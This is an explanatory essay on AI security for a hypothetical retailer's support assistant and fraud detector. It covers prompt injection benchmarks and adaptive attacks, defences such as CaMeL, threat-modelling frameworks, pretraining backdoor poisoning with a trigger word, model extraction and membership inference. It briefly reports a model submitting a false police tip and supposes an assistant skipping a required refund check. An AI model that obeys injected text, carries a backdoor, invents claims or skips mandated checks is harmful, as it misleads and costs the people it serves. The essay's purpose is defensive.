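Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures from an external benchmark. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. It was 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of model can change this risk tenfold. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 web browsing tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 found few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content.

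In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether such results mean that the problem is solved. They built 100 scenarios in which a model uses tools for a user and an attacker can alter the text that one tool returns. The attacker tried to make the model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the model record a blood pressure reading. Because the goals are harmless, the scenarios test whether a model ignores planted instructions without giving it credit for recognising that an action would be criminal.

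Sixteen attacking agents worked in eight teams of two. They shared notes, compared their best attempts on a leaderboard, and together had up to 320 tries per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, the target models resisted the attacks in the following shares of scenarios.

| Target model | Held out for 150 tries | Held out for all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
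| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The attacker's strength mattered as much as the target's. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in at least 99% of scenarios. A retailer that tests its assistant with last year's attacking model could therefore get a nearly perfect result and still be vulnerable to this year's.

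Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, so their figures aren't for a finished product. A model might also refuse an obviously harmful action more often than a harmless one, but that would do little to protect the retailer, because a $30 refund requested in a customer's email looks normal.

Expert attackers are also becoming less scarce as automated attacks improve. In one part of the study by Nasr and colleagues, human participants together broke every scenario, while automated search broke 69%. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded in 84% of a different set of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes another automated attacker, which was trained against a series of increasingly robust models and then beat both frontier models and leading defences.

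Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it safer. Help Net Security reports that researchers retrained copies of a small model, each on the output of a different attack tool. One tool had produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it thousands of times. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. A supplier that says it tested its product against thousands of attacks should be able to say how many different techniques they represent.

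The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, discussed a public challenge in which an email-reading assistant withstood 6,000 attempts. Willison (2026) accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against any deployment in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. By that test, the retailer should worry more about the order lookup, which could irreversibly expose a home address, than about refunds, where it can absorb a $50 loss.

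### Fixed safeguards outside the model

Classical security offers a defence that does not depend on the model resisting prompt injection. A company using it accepts that an attacker may fool the model and has conventional code check the model's actions before they take effect. This code, called a reference monitor, must check every action, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the security company LaunchSafe, classify a group of recent defences as reference monitors.

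The best-known of these is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The process is roughly as follows:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the entries and emails them to the boss.
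2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires someone to understand untrusted text, such as the calendar entries, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a result.
4. The interpreter tags each piece of data with its source and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy and blocks the call if it breaks the policy.

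A stranger may have sent the user a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to forward her files. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model cannot forward anything, and the program has no line that forwards files. As in a parameterised query, the structure is fixed before the untrusted text arrives. But unlike a database, which only stores or compares a value, the quarantined model interprets the text, so the invitation could still change what the email to the boss says.

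On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. The undefended system completed 84%, so the protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about one in 12. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which a company renting a model pays for. These figures come from Narisetty and colleagues' summary, which also reports that CaMeL's designers demonstrated side channels (indirect ways for information to leak).

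Narisetty and colleagues also warn that developers have tested these designs mainly against fixed attacks, the same method that once made weaker defences look strong. They ran a small adaptive test on a related design, Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to beat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Because they used one small model and one attack template, they describe the result only as consistent with the idea that fixed rules are harder to beat than detectors.

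Mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used proof-checking software to study agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted. An injection cannot make such an agent leak anything it would not have leaked otherwise, provided that the monitor withdraws every tool an injected instruction could use no later than the first untrusted read and never restores them. The proof's assumptions include that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the attacker cannot observe timing.

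The order of events is critical because if the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses its ability to send messages, an injected instruction can make it send the secret before that ability is removed. The protection also limits legitimate use, since an agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it. Dongol's proof covers data leaks but not hijacked actions, so it doesn't rule out an unwanted refund.

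### Design patterns for less general agents

CaMeL does not quite fit the support assistant because it relies on a trusted user whose request determines the plan, and the retailer's requests come from strangers. If the model wrote its plan after reading a fraudster's email, the fraudster would be able to influence the plan.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six ways to build more limited agents.

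| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model handles each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
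| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools handles untrusted text | Corrupt the second model's answer |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that conventional software runs, as in CaMeL | Change data that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

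One of their case studies is a furniture retailer's chatbot, which can file returns and cancel orders. They suggest the action-selector and context minimisation for it, because the main threat is the customer's own message. They also suggest using conventional code to control whose orders the chatbot can access, for example by asking customers to log in before any return. With these restrictions, the chatbot may wrongly refuse an honest request that the designers did not foresee, because the request matches nothing on the list of allowed actions.

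### Applying the privilege rule to refunds

David C's post includes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Narisetty and colleagues find the same idea in Biba's integrity model, a classic computer security model. In Biba's model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer authorise actions that require a higher level.

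A person who emails the retailer may request a refund but not issue one. Under the rule, the model must lose the refund tool as soon as it reads the email, so something else must decide whether to issue the refund. The retailer could have conventional code require the customer to log in and then fetch only that customer's orders. The model, without any tools, would read the email and fill in a form with an order number and one reason from a fixed list, such as "parcel never arrived". Code would then check that the order belongs to the customer, that the carrier has no record of delivery, and that nobody has already refunded it. If these checks pass and the price is below $50, the code would refund the price paid to the original card, and an employee would handle all other requests.

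A hidden instruction can still make the model fill in the form wrongly. But the fraudster could have made the same false claim by filling in the form himself, so the injection gains him nothing. Dongol makes a similar comparison for leaks, counting an injection as a breach only if it reveals something a genuine request would not. The retailer still has to deal with customers who lie about missing parcels, as it did before it had an assistant.

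The rule also covers text that arrives by other routes. If the sender of a gift typed the delivery notes in the order record, the model is reading text from two people and should keep only the privileges that both have. An honest customer may also paste in a fraudster's message. The software would attribute that text to the customer, which could give the fraudster the customer's privileges, so the retailer should ask for separate confirmation before it changes something like a delivery address.

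Approvals need the same care. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and an injected instruction uses up the approval to send a different message first. If an employee's click unlocked the refund tool for one use, a fraudster might exploit it in the same way. The employee should instead approve a specific amount for a specific order, and the code should refuse anything else.

All this makes the assistant less capable. The Record reports that the person who wrote the rule David C found on social media acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Suppose the retailer gets 50 refund requests a day and 35 of them fit the form. An employee who spends four minutes on each of the other 15 will need an hour a day. In return, the largest loss no longer depends on how well the model resists a cleverly written email.

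The model contains no equivalent of the parameterised query, and a security team looking for one may buy a detector in the mistaken belief that it is one. Least privilege and independent checks on every action do carry over, because they don't rely on the model to tell instructions from data. But they carry over only in part, because the model still has to interpret the email and may still write the reply, and a fraudster can influence both within the limits the code allows.

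## Threat models and vocabularies for machine learning

A security team that can contain prompt injection still has to notice the other ways the support assistant could do harm. Teams usually look for threats by going through a checklist of threat types for each part of the system. A checklist is useful only if it leads someone to think of the right threat, so both old and new checklists should be judged by what a team would find with them.

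### STRIDE and the support assistant

The best-known checklist is STRIDE, named after the initials of six threat types. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, and a 2004 book helped Microsoft popularise it. A team applying STRIDE to the support assistant might produce this list.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
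| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger writes as a customer and asks for that customer's order details |
| Tampering | Altering data or software without permission | An intruder rewrites the refund policy that the software adds to the prompt |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can prove | A customer denies having received a refund, and the company kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Showing data to someone who may not see it | The assistant sends one customer's address to another |
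| Denial of service | Stopping others from using the system | A flood of emails uses up the day's budget for the rented model |
| Elevation of privilege | Doing something one has no permission to do | A junior employee finds a way to approve refunds above his limit |

A competent team could write this table without knowing how model training works, but threats specific to machine learning are harder to find this way.

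| Machine learning threat | Would STRIDE lead a team to it? |
|---|---|
| Theft of the model's parameters from a server | Yes, as information disclosure |
| Emails that make the model write very long, expensive answers | Yes, as denial of service |
| Prompt injection | Only if an analyst knows of it, as elevation of privilege |
| Data poisoning (corrupting training data) | Only if an analyst knows of it, as tampering |
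| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | Only if an analyst knows of it, as information disclosure |
| Training-data inference (learning about the training data from the model's outputs) | Only if an analyst knows of it, as information disclosure |
| A customer who gets the assistant to write abusive jokes in the company's name | No, because nobody loses data or access |
| The assistant misreading the refund policy | No, because there is no attacker |

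Data poisoning is easy to classify as tampering, but an analyst who hasn't heard of the attack may not think to look for it. An analyst checking for tampering would ask who has permission to edit the company's files, whereas someone who wants to poison a language model may only have to edit his own web page, which requires nobody's permission.

The Infosecurity Magazine piece also argues that STRIDE fits generative AI poorly because STRIDE's creators had deterministic software in mind. This objection is weaker, since a list of what could go wrong doesn't depend on how often it goes wrong. Randomness causes more trouble later, when the team has to check whether its controls work.

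### Three newer vocabularies

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities are probably the most useful for a threat model, because they determine which attacks are possible. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish "query access", which means sending inputs and seeing outputs, from control over training data. A stranger who emails the support assistant has query access. He gains some control over training data only if the retailer later trains a model on the emails it receives.

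The taxonomy omits attacks on the computers and platforms that run AI because conventional cybersecurity taxonomies cover them, so a team that used only this taxonomy would have no entry for a stolen password.

ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both list tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, and techniques, which are ways to achieve them. ATLAS adds mitigations and case studies, and since September 2025 it has graded the evidence behind each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the grade "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A small security team could reasonably leave such techniques until it has dealt with those that criminals already use.

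In February, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to investigate OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. Its analysts matched attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of steps, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. A control at a chokepoint can block several attacks. Consistent names help because two reports that describe the same step in different words may appear unrelated.

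The OWASP list is shorter and more practical. It ranks the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models, and OWASP (2026) published the current edition on August 3. SC Media gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
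9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Excessive agency means a system can do more than its task requires, which violates least privilege. Improper output handling means other software uses the model's output without checking it. If the retailer's software inserted an order number from the model directly into a database query, a fraudster might be able to use the model to carry out an SQL injection. Misinformation is unusual on a security list because it can occur without an attacker.

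OWASP says the new edition is based on thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, said in OWASP's announcement that no earlier edition had compared the community's ranking with a large body of incident data. In his view, expert judgement and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity sells security for agents, so he has a commercial interest in this priority, but it makes sense for the retailer, which can remove a permission more easily than it can make a model reliable.

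### Data poisoning

Vassilev and colleagues classify data poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at almost everything. Targeted poisoning changes its output for a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning makes it misbehave only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A developer can usually detect availability poisoning from the drop in accuracy, but a backdoored model may pass every test, because the testers don't know the trigger.

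Real cases of poisoning have mostly involved systems that kept learning from their users. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead the model behind Gmail's spam filter. A company can prevent this kind of poisoning by not training on data from strangers, or by reviewing that data first.

Pre-training is harder to protect because the text comes from the public web. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models impractical to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

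The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

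Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The test compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token. An average loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, meaning each token is about as hard to predict as a coin toss. An increase of more than 50 with the trigger indicated noticeably degraded text.

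The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the text, a share used in earlier research, an attacker would have needed about 7,100 such documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

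In fine-tuning, which more companies do themselves, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. A company therefore can't rely on a large volume of clean data to counteract a few poisoned examples.

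The backdoor in the pre-training result only made models produce gibberish, a simple behaviour that does limited damage, and the researchers didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since found that backdoors planted in pre-training can survive clean later training in agents of up to 4 billion parameters and make them run an attacker's commands.

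An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted in a web page's comments has a 0.13% chance of ending up in that data. Getting 250 documents in would take about 192,000 comments (250 / 0.0013), which automated posting could produce.

The retailer can't inspect its provider's training data, but it can ask how the provider screens that data and make sure a model with a backdoor couldn't do much damage. The independent refund checks that limit prompt injection would work here too, because they don't depend on why the model made a bad request.

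### Model extraction and training-data inference

In model extraction, an attacker learns about a model's design or parameters by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. Suppose the retailer has trained its own fraud detector and charges other shops to use it. A shop sends 20 numbers describing an order, x₁ to x₂₀, and receives the probability *p* that the order is fraudulent. If the detector is a logistic regression, a simple and common kind of model, then:

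ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

The shop knows *p* and the 20 numbers, but not the 20 weights, w₁ to w₂₀, or the constant *b*. With 21 suitably chosen orders, it gets 21 equations for these 21 unknowns and can solve them to obtain the whole model. The shop had paid for every answer, so none of its queries would appear in a log of unauthorised access. If the detector returned only "accept" or "hold", each answer would reveal much less, and copying the model would take many more queries.

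Neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that exact extraction is impossible, so attackers aim for a model that performs about as well. An approximate copy may be enough, because they can practise on it in private. Researchers got past an email filter from the security company Proofpoint by training and studying such a copy.

Training-data inference attacks reveal information about the data used to train a model. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers individual records. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the dataset as a whole, such as the proportion of people in it with a sensitive characteristic. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the dataset, which can be harmful by itself if, for example, everyone in the dataset has a rare disease.

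A simple form of membership inference relies on the fact that training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the model was trained on it. Suppose the retailer has fine-tuned a model on old customer emails, and its average loss on those emails is 1.0 per token. An attacker who already has a copy of a customer's complaint finds that the model's loss on it is 0.3 and concludes that the retailer trained on it. The method makes mistakes, because a bland email such as "Where is my parcel?" is easy to predict whether or not the model was trained on it. More careful attackers train comparison models with and without the record and check which group the target model resembles.

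Locking away the original emails doesn't help, because the parameters already carry traces of them. The retailer could leave personal data out of training or use differential privacy, which adds randomness to the training process. In its basic form, differential privacy guarantees that for any two datasets that differ by one record, and any set of possible results:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record)

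A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, including one customer's email can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The added randomness may make the model less accurate, so the company has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy.

### Starting from assets

In *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025), Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of the chip maker Intel propose a method that requires less of each analyst. A team using a catalogue such as ATLAS checks one attack at a time to see whether it would work against its product, and has to go through the product again for each new attack. The Intel method starts from the assets, so the team can analyse the product once and reuse the result.

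Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list eight types of AI asset: inputs, outputs, details about outputs such as confidence scores, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters (settings for the model, its data and its training), the criteria for testing or monitoring a model, and the results of those tests. The team records what an attacker could do to each asset. Confidentiality and integrity are too coarse for this, so the researchers split each into four.

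| Property | What an attacker might be able to do |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Read all of the asset; read part of it; infer something about it; observe when the system uses it |
| Integrity | Change anything; make limited changes; influence it indirectly; contribute to it without being able to read it |
| Availability | Withhold it |

The most valuable addition is the ability to contribute data. Strangers can add email to a mailbox, which rarely matters in ordinary security but matters a great deal if the mailbox later becomes training data.

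If the retailer plans to fine-tune its assistant's model on last year's emails, the analysis would go roughly like this:

1. The team lists the old emails as a dataset and new emails as inputs.
2. It records that anyone with an email account can contribute to the dataset and write an input.
3. For the rented model, whose training it can't see, the team writes down what it assumes an attacker could have done, and why.
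4. It compares these records with a library of attacks, each described by the least an attacker must be able to do. A backdoor requires contributing to the training data and making limited changes to an input.
5. A stranger can do both, so the team adds backdoors to its threat model and chooses a control.

Removing either ability would stop the attack. The retailer can't prevent strangers from emailing it, but it can fine-tune only on emails that an employee has reviewed.

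This method lets people contribute what they know without learning everything else. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a hardware engineer who finds that a fault lets an attacker briefly alter a model's parameters. The engineer records that fact, and the library connects it to attacks the engineer may never have heard of. Someone still has to know the attacks to write the library, but the method reduces the number of people who need the specialist vocabulary.

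Its weak point is the third step. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest that a team might justify trusting a large AI company more than an anonymous account. That is sensible for the company's own servers but less reassuring for training data, because a reputable developer that trains on the public web can also pick up poisoned documents.

### Treating the model as a threat actor

A threat model usually lists people as threat actors, the parties who might cause harm. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper from the security company NCC Group, proposes adding the language model to the list because of prompt injection and because models can't be relied on to behave consistently even without an attacker. Designers should therefore withhold from the model anything they would not give a threat actor, and use conventional code to check its output.

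Treating the model as a possible threat actor goes further than the idea of a confused deputy, which focuses on whoever is asking. If an honest customer asks for a refund and the model requests it twice, a check on whether the customer may ask for a refund passes both times. A team that sees the model as a possible threat would also want a rule that each order can be refunded only once, whoever asks. In an example from nccdavid, a model in a factory decides when conditions are dangerous enough to stop production. The factory can keep the model, provided that separate equipment checks for known dangers and stops the machines if the model fails to.

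Taken literally, the proposal would make the support assistant useless, because a threat actor would not be allowed to read orders. nccdavid accepts that a model without access to data or actions has limited uses. The proposal works better as a question about each permission, which is what would happen if the model used it in the worst possible way. The term "threat actor" also suggests hostile intent, but a model can issue the same refund twice without intending harm.

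nccdavid concludes that AI systems don't necessarily require new security practices. The threat model gains an entry, but the controls are access restrictions and output checks that security teams already use.

### The case for and against new words

The case for new vocabulary is that a team can't list threats it has no names for. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends that teams assess ATLAS because, in its experience, teams without shared terms often overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. For example, a team might list "information disclosure" as a threat to the fraud detector, encrypt the model's parameters and do nothing more. The category would be right and the control sensible, but a customer could still copy the model with 21 queries.

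But this claim is too strong. Someone who understands how a model learns from examples could work out that bad examples are dangerous without hearing the word "poisoning". Michael Novack, of the threat modelling firm Shostack + Associates, takes roughly this view. In *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, he criticises both those who think AI security contains nothing new and those who think it needs entirely new methods. He argues that lists of threats go out of date quickly, so security staff should learn how data pipelines, training and deployment work and derive the threats themselves. Novack was announcing a course that teaches this approach. A team with a deadline may still prefer a list.

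Detailed lists of threats go out of date faster than broad ones. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, 84 in November. In May, MITRE (2026) reported that one of its projects had helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A catalogue can still lag behind the attacks. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats from research papers, a database of AI incidents and ATLAS. They reported that ATLAS lacked several of these threats, including ways to steal models that companies offer online. OWASP's broad categories have changed much less. The security company Akamai describes the 2026 list as mostly the earlier risks in a new order. Staff could therefore learn a few broad categories and look up individual techniques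 when they need them.

Separate vocabularies can also lead a company to record one problem as two. A data scientist might report "label flipping" in the fraud detector, meaning that someone has marked fraudulent orders as honest in its training data. A security analyst might report the same problem as "tampering". The company's list of risks would then show two minor problems with different owners, each of whom might assume that the other was dealing with it. New names can also duplicate each other, as when nccdavid calls the poisoning of training data a "Water Table Attack". OWASP reduces the confusion by linking its risks to the corresponding entries in ATLAS and other frameworks.

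A practical test is whether a term changes which control the team chooses.

| Term | Nearest existing idea | Control the existing idea suggests | Control the term suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering | Restrict who can edit stored data | Check where training examples come from |
| Model extraction | Information disclosure | Encrypt the parameters | Limit queries and hide exact probabilities |
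| Membership inference | Information disclosure | Restrict access to the training data | Leave out personal data or use differential privacy |
| Model as threat actor | Confused deputy | Check the requester's permission | Also check actions that nobody requested |
| Excessive agency | Breach of least privilege | Remove unnecessary permissions | Remove unnecessary permissions |
| Water Table Attack | Data poisoning | Check where training examples come from | Check where training examples come from |

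By this test, a security team doesn't need the terms "excessive agency" or "Water Table Attack". A developer who has never heard of least privilege might still benefit from "excessive agency", because it leads that person to a different decision. A term's usefulness also depends on the system. If the retailer only rents a model, extraction is mainly the provider's concern, and knowing the term changes none of the retailer's own controls. If the retailer starts selling access to a fraud detector, knowing the term could lead it to add controls that prevent the loss of the product.

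## Harm without an outside attacker

The strongest argument that security is not enough is that security threat models assume an adversary, so they miss machine learning harms that don't involve one. STRIDE, for example, has no category for a support assistant that misreads the refund policy. A company that relies on these models misses those harms too.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Four things that could go wrong at the retailer help to test them.

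### Four harms at the retailer

Suppose an honest customer asks a retailer's support assistant how long she has to return a coat. The assistant says 60 days, but the written policy allows 30. If she returns the coat on day 45, the retailer must either refund her or break the promise its assistant made. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds on bereavement fares.

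The retailer's fraud detector also holds some honest orders by mistake. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 honest customers, of whom 1,000 recently moved to the country and have short payment histories. The detector wrongly holds 6% of these newcomers' orders and 1% of everyone else's. If each customer places one order, it wrongly holds 60 orders from newcomers and 90 from everyone else. That is only 1.5% of all honest orders, but newcomers place 40% of the orders wrongly held while making up 10% of the customers.

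A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. Suppose the detector was trained on orders from a period when the retailer sold almost entirely at home, and it holds half of all honest orders with a foreign address. With 20 such orders a day, it delays 10 customers. Then the retailer opens in three more countries, 300 honest foreign orders arrive each day, and the detector delays 150 customers. Specialists call this change in a model's inputs drift, and it can happen while the parameters stay the same.

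Finally, suppose the system prompt requires the assistant to check with the carrier before any refund. The carrier's service is down, and the model requests a refund without checking. The software pays it, and the complaint is closed. The customer is honest, and the assistant's account has permission to issue refunds.

Some harms have no adversary, although one may appear later. A customer who notices that the assistant invents generous policies can start asking leading questions, and a defence against this would also help with honest customers. The detector's treatment of newcomers, by contrast, harms them whether or not anyone exploits it.

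### Threat sources other than attackers

The claim that security threat models assume an adversary is much weaker, because NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) lists four kinds of threat source, and only one of them is hostile.

| Threat source | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | People or organisations that deliberately exploit weaknesses | A fraudster sends false refund claims |
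| Accidental | Mistakes people make in their ordinary work | An employee uploads last year's refund policy |
| Structural | Failures of equipment or software, including in conditions they were not designed for | The fraud detector meets orders unlike its training data |
| Environmental | Disasters, and failures of infrastructure the organisation does not control | A power cut closes the model provider's data centre |

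Under the guide, the team rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, and rates the other sources by how wide their effects could be. A vulnerability doesn't need an attacker either, as with the office door that misidentifies a stranger as an employee.

This reply defeats the argument as stated, but the argument works with a small change. NIST defines a threat as something that could do harm through unauthorised access to information, its destruction, disclosure or modification, or denial of service. The definition allows for many causes of harm but far fewer forms of it. When the assistant invents a 60-day return period, nobody has gained access to anything or altered a record. Mijares Torres (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*, mentions a similar real incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide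 case. The model did not have to break into anything, because a public tip line accepts messages from strangers.

| Harm | Closest source in the guide | Breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented return period | Structural | No | Comparing replies with the written policy |
| Worse treatment of newcomers | None, if the detector works as designed | No | Comparing error rates between groups |
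| Drift | Structural | Arguably availability, for customers whose orders are held | Comparing held orders with those that proved fraudulent |
| Skipped carrier check | Structural, if it counts as a software failure | Arguably integrity, since the refund lacked authority | Comparing refunds with records of carrier checks |

The retailer could bring both harms under security by writing more policies. It could require that replies match the published terms and that the detector wrongly hold no more than 2% of any group's orders. Both harms would then violate a policy, and their causes would count as vulnerabilities. But whoever writes the second policy has to know that error rates should be compared by group, which groups the law protects, and that a detector can have equal rates of one kind of error across groups and unequal rates of another. Widening the definition of security would make the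 security team responsible for these harms without giving it that knowledge.

It is harder to establish whether teams use the non-adversarial categories in practice. They certainly plan for fires, power cuts and careless colleagues, mostly because these stop systems from working. The guide also lets a team leave such causes out. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, applies the guide to the domain name system in its outline *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*. The outline offers a broad scope, which covers all sources, adversarial or not, and a narrow one, which might cover a single source.

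Most of the common tools for AI systems, including STRIDE and ATLAS, are built around attackers. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the official categories for harm without an outside attacker often go unused where machine learning would need them most. A good team can still look beyond its checklists.

### Safety and security

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants have long dealt with harm that nobody intends, and they call this work safety. In a 2023 paper for the security company Trail of Bits, the systems safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf applied their methods to AI risk assessment. She objected that AI developers had confused safety with whether a model follows their intentions or values. She proposed starting from an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work.

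For the fraud detector, the domain might consist of the countries, currencies and order sizes in the training data. A new country would fall outside that domain, so the retailer would know to test the detector before taking orders there. A language model's domain is harder to define because nobody can list everything customers might write. The retailer can still give the model a job narrower than its abilities, such as answering questions about existing orders.

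*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes the two fields by cause, with safety dealing with unintentional failures and security with intentional adversarial actions. It criticizes the interchangeable use of the two terms, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, which includes malicious use under safety. It also acknowledges that misuse is hard to classify.

Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety from security by objective. Safety addresses the undesirable consequences of AI failures, whereas security protects particular components, properties or functions of a system. They think this distinction may clarify a dispute over whether jailbreaks matter. If a jailbroken chatbot reveals something that any search engine would find, the consequences are small, but a restriction has still failed, and it may fail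 again when the information is more dangerous.

Dividing safety from security by objective seems more useful to a company than dividing them by cause, because one event can involve both objectives. If the assistant refunds the same order twice, nobody knows at first whether a fraudster or an error caused it. Under a division by cause, the retailer has to find out before it can decide who should handle the case. Under a division by objective, one person can work out who lost money while another checks whether the refund tool's limits held.

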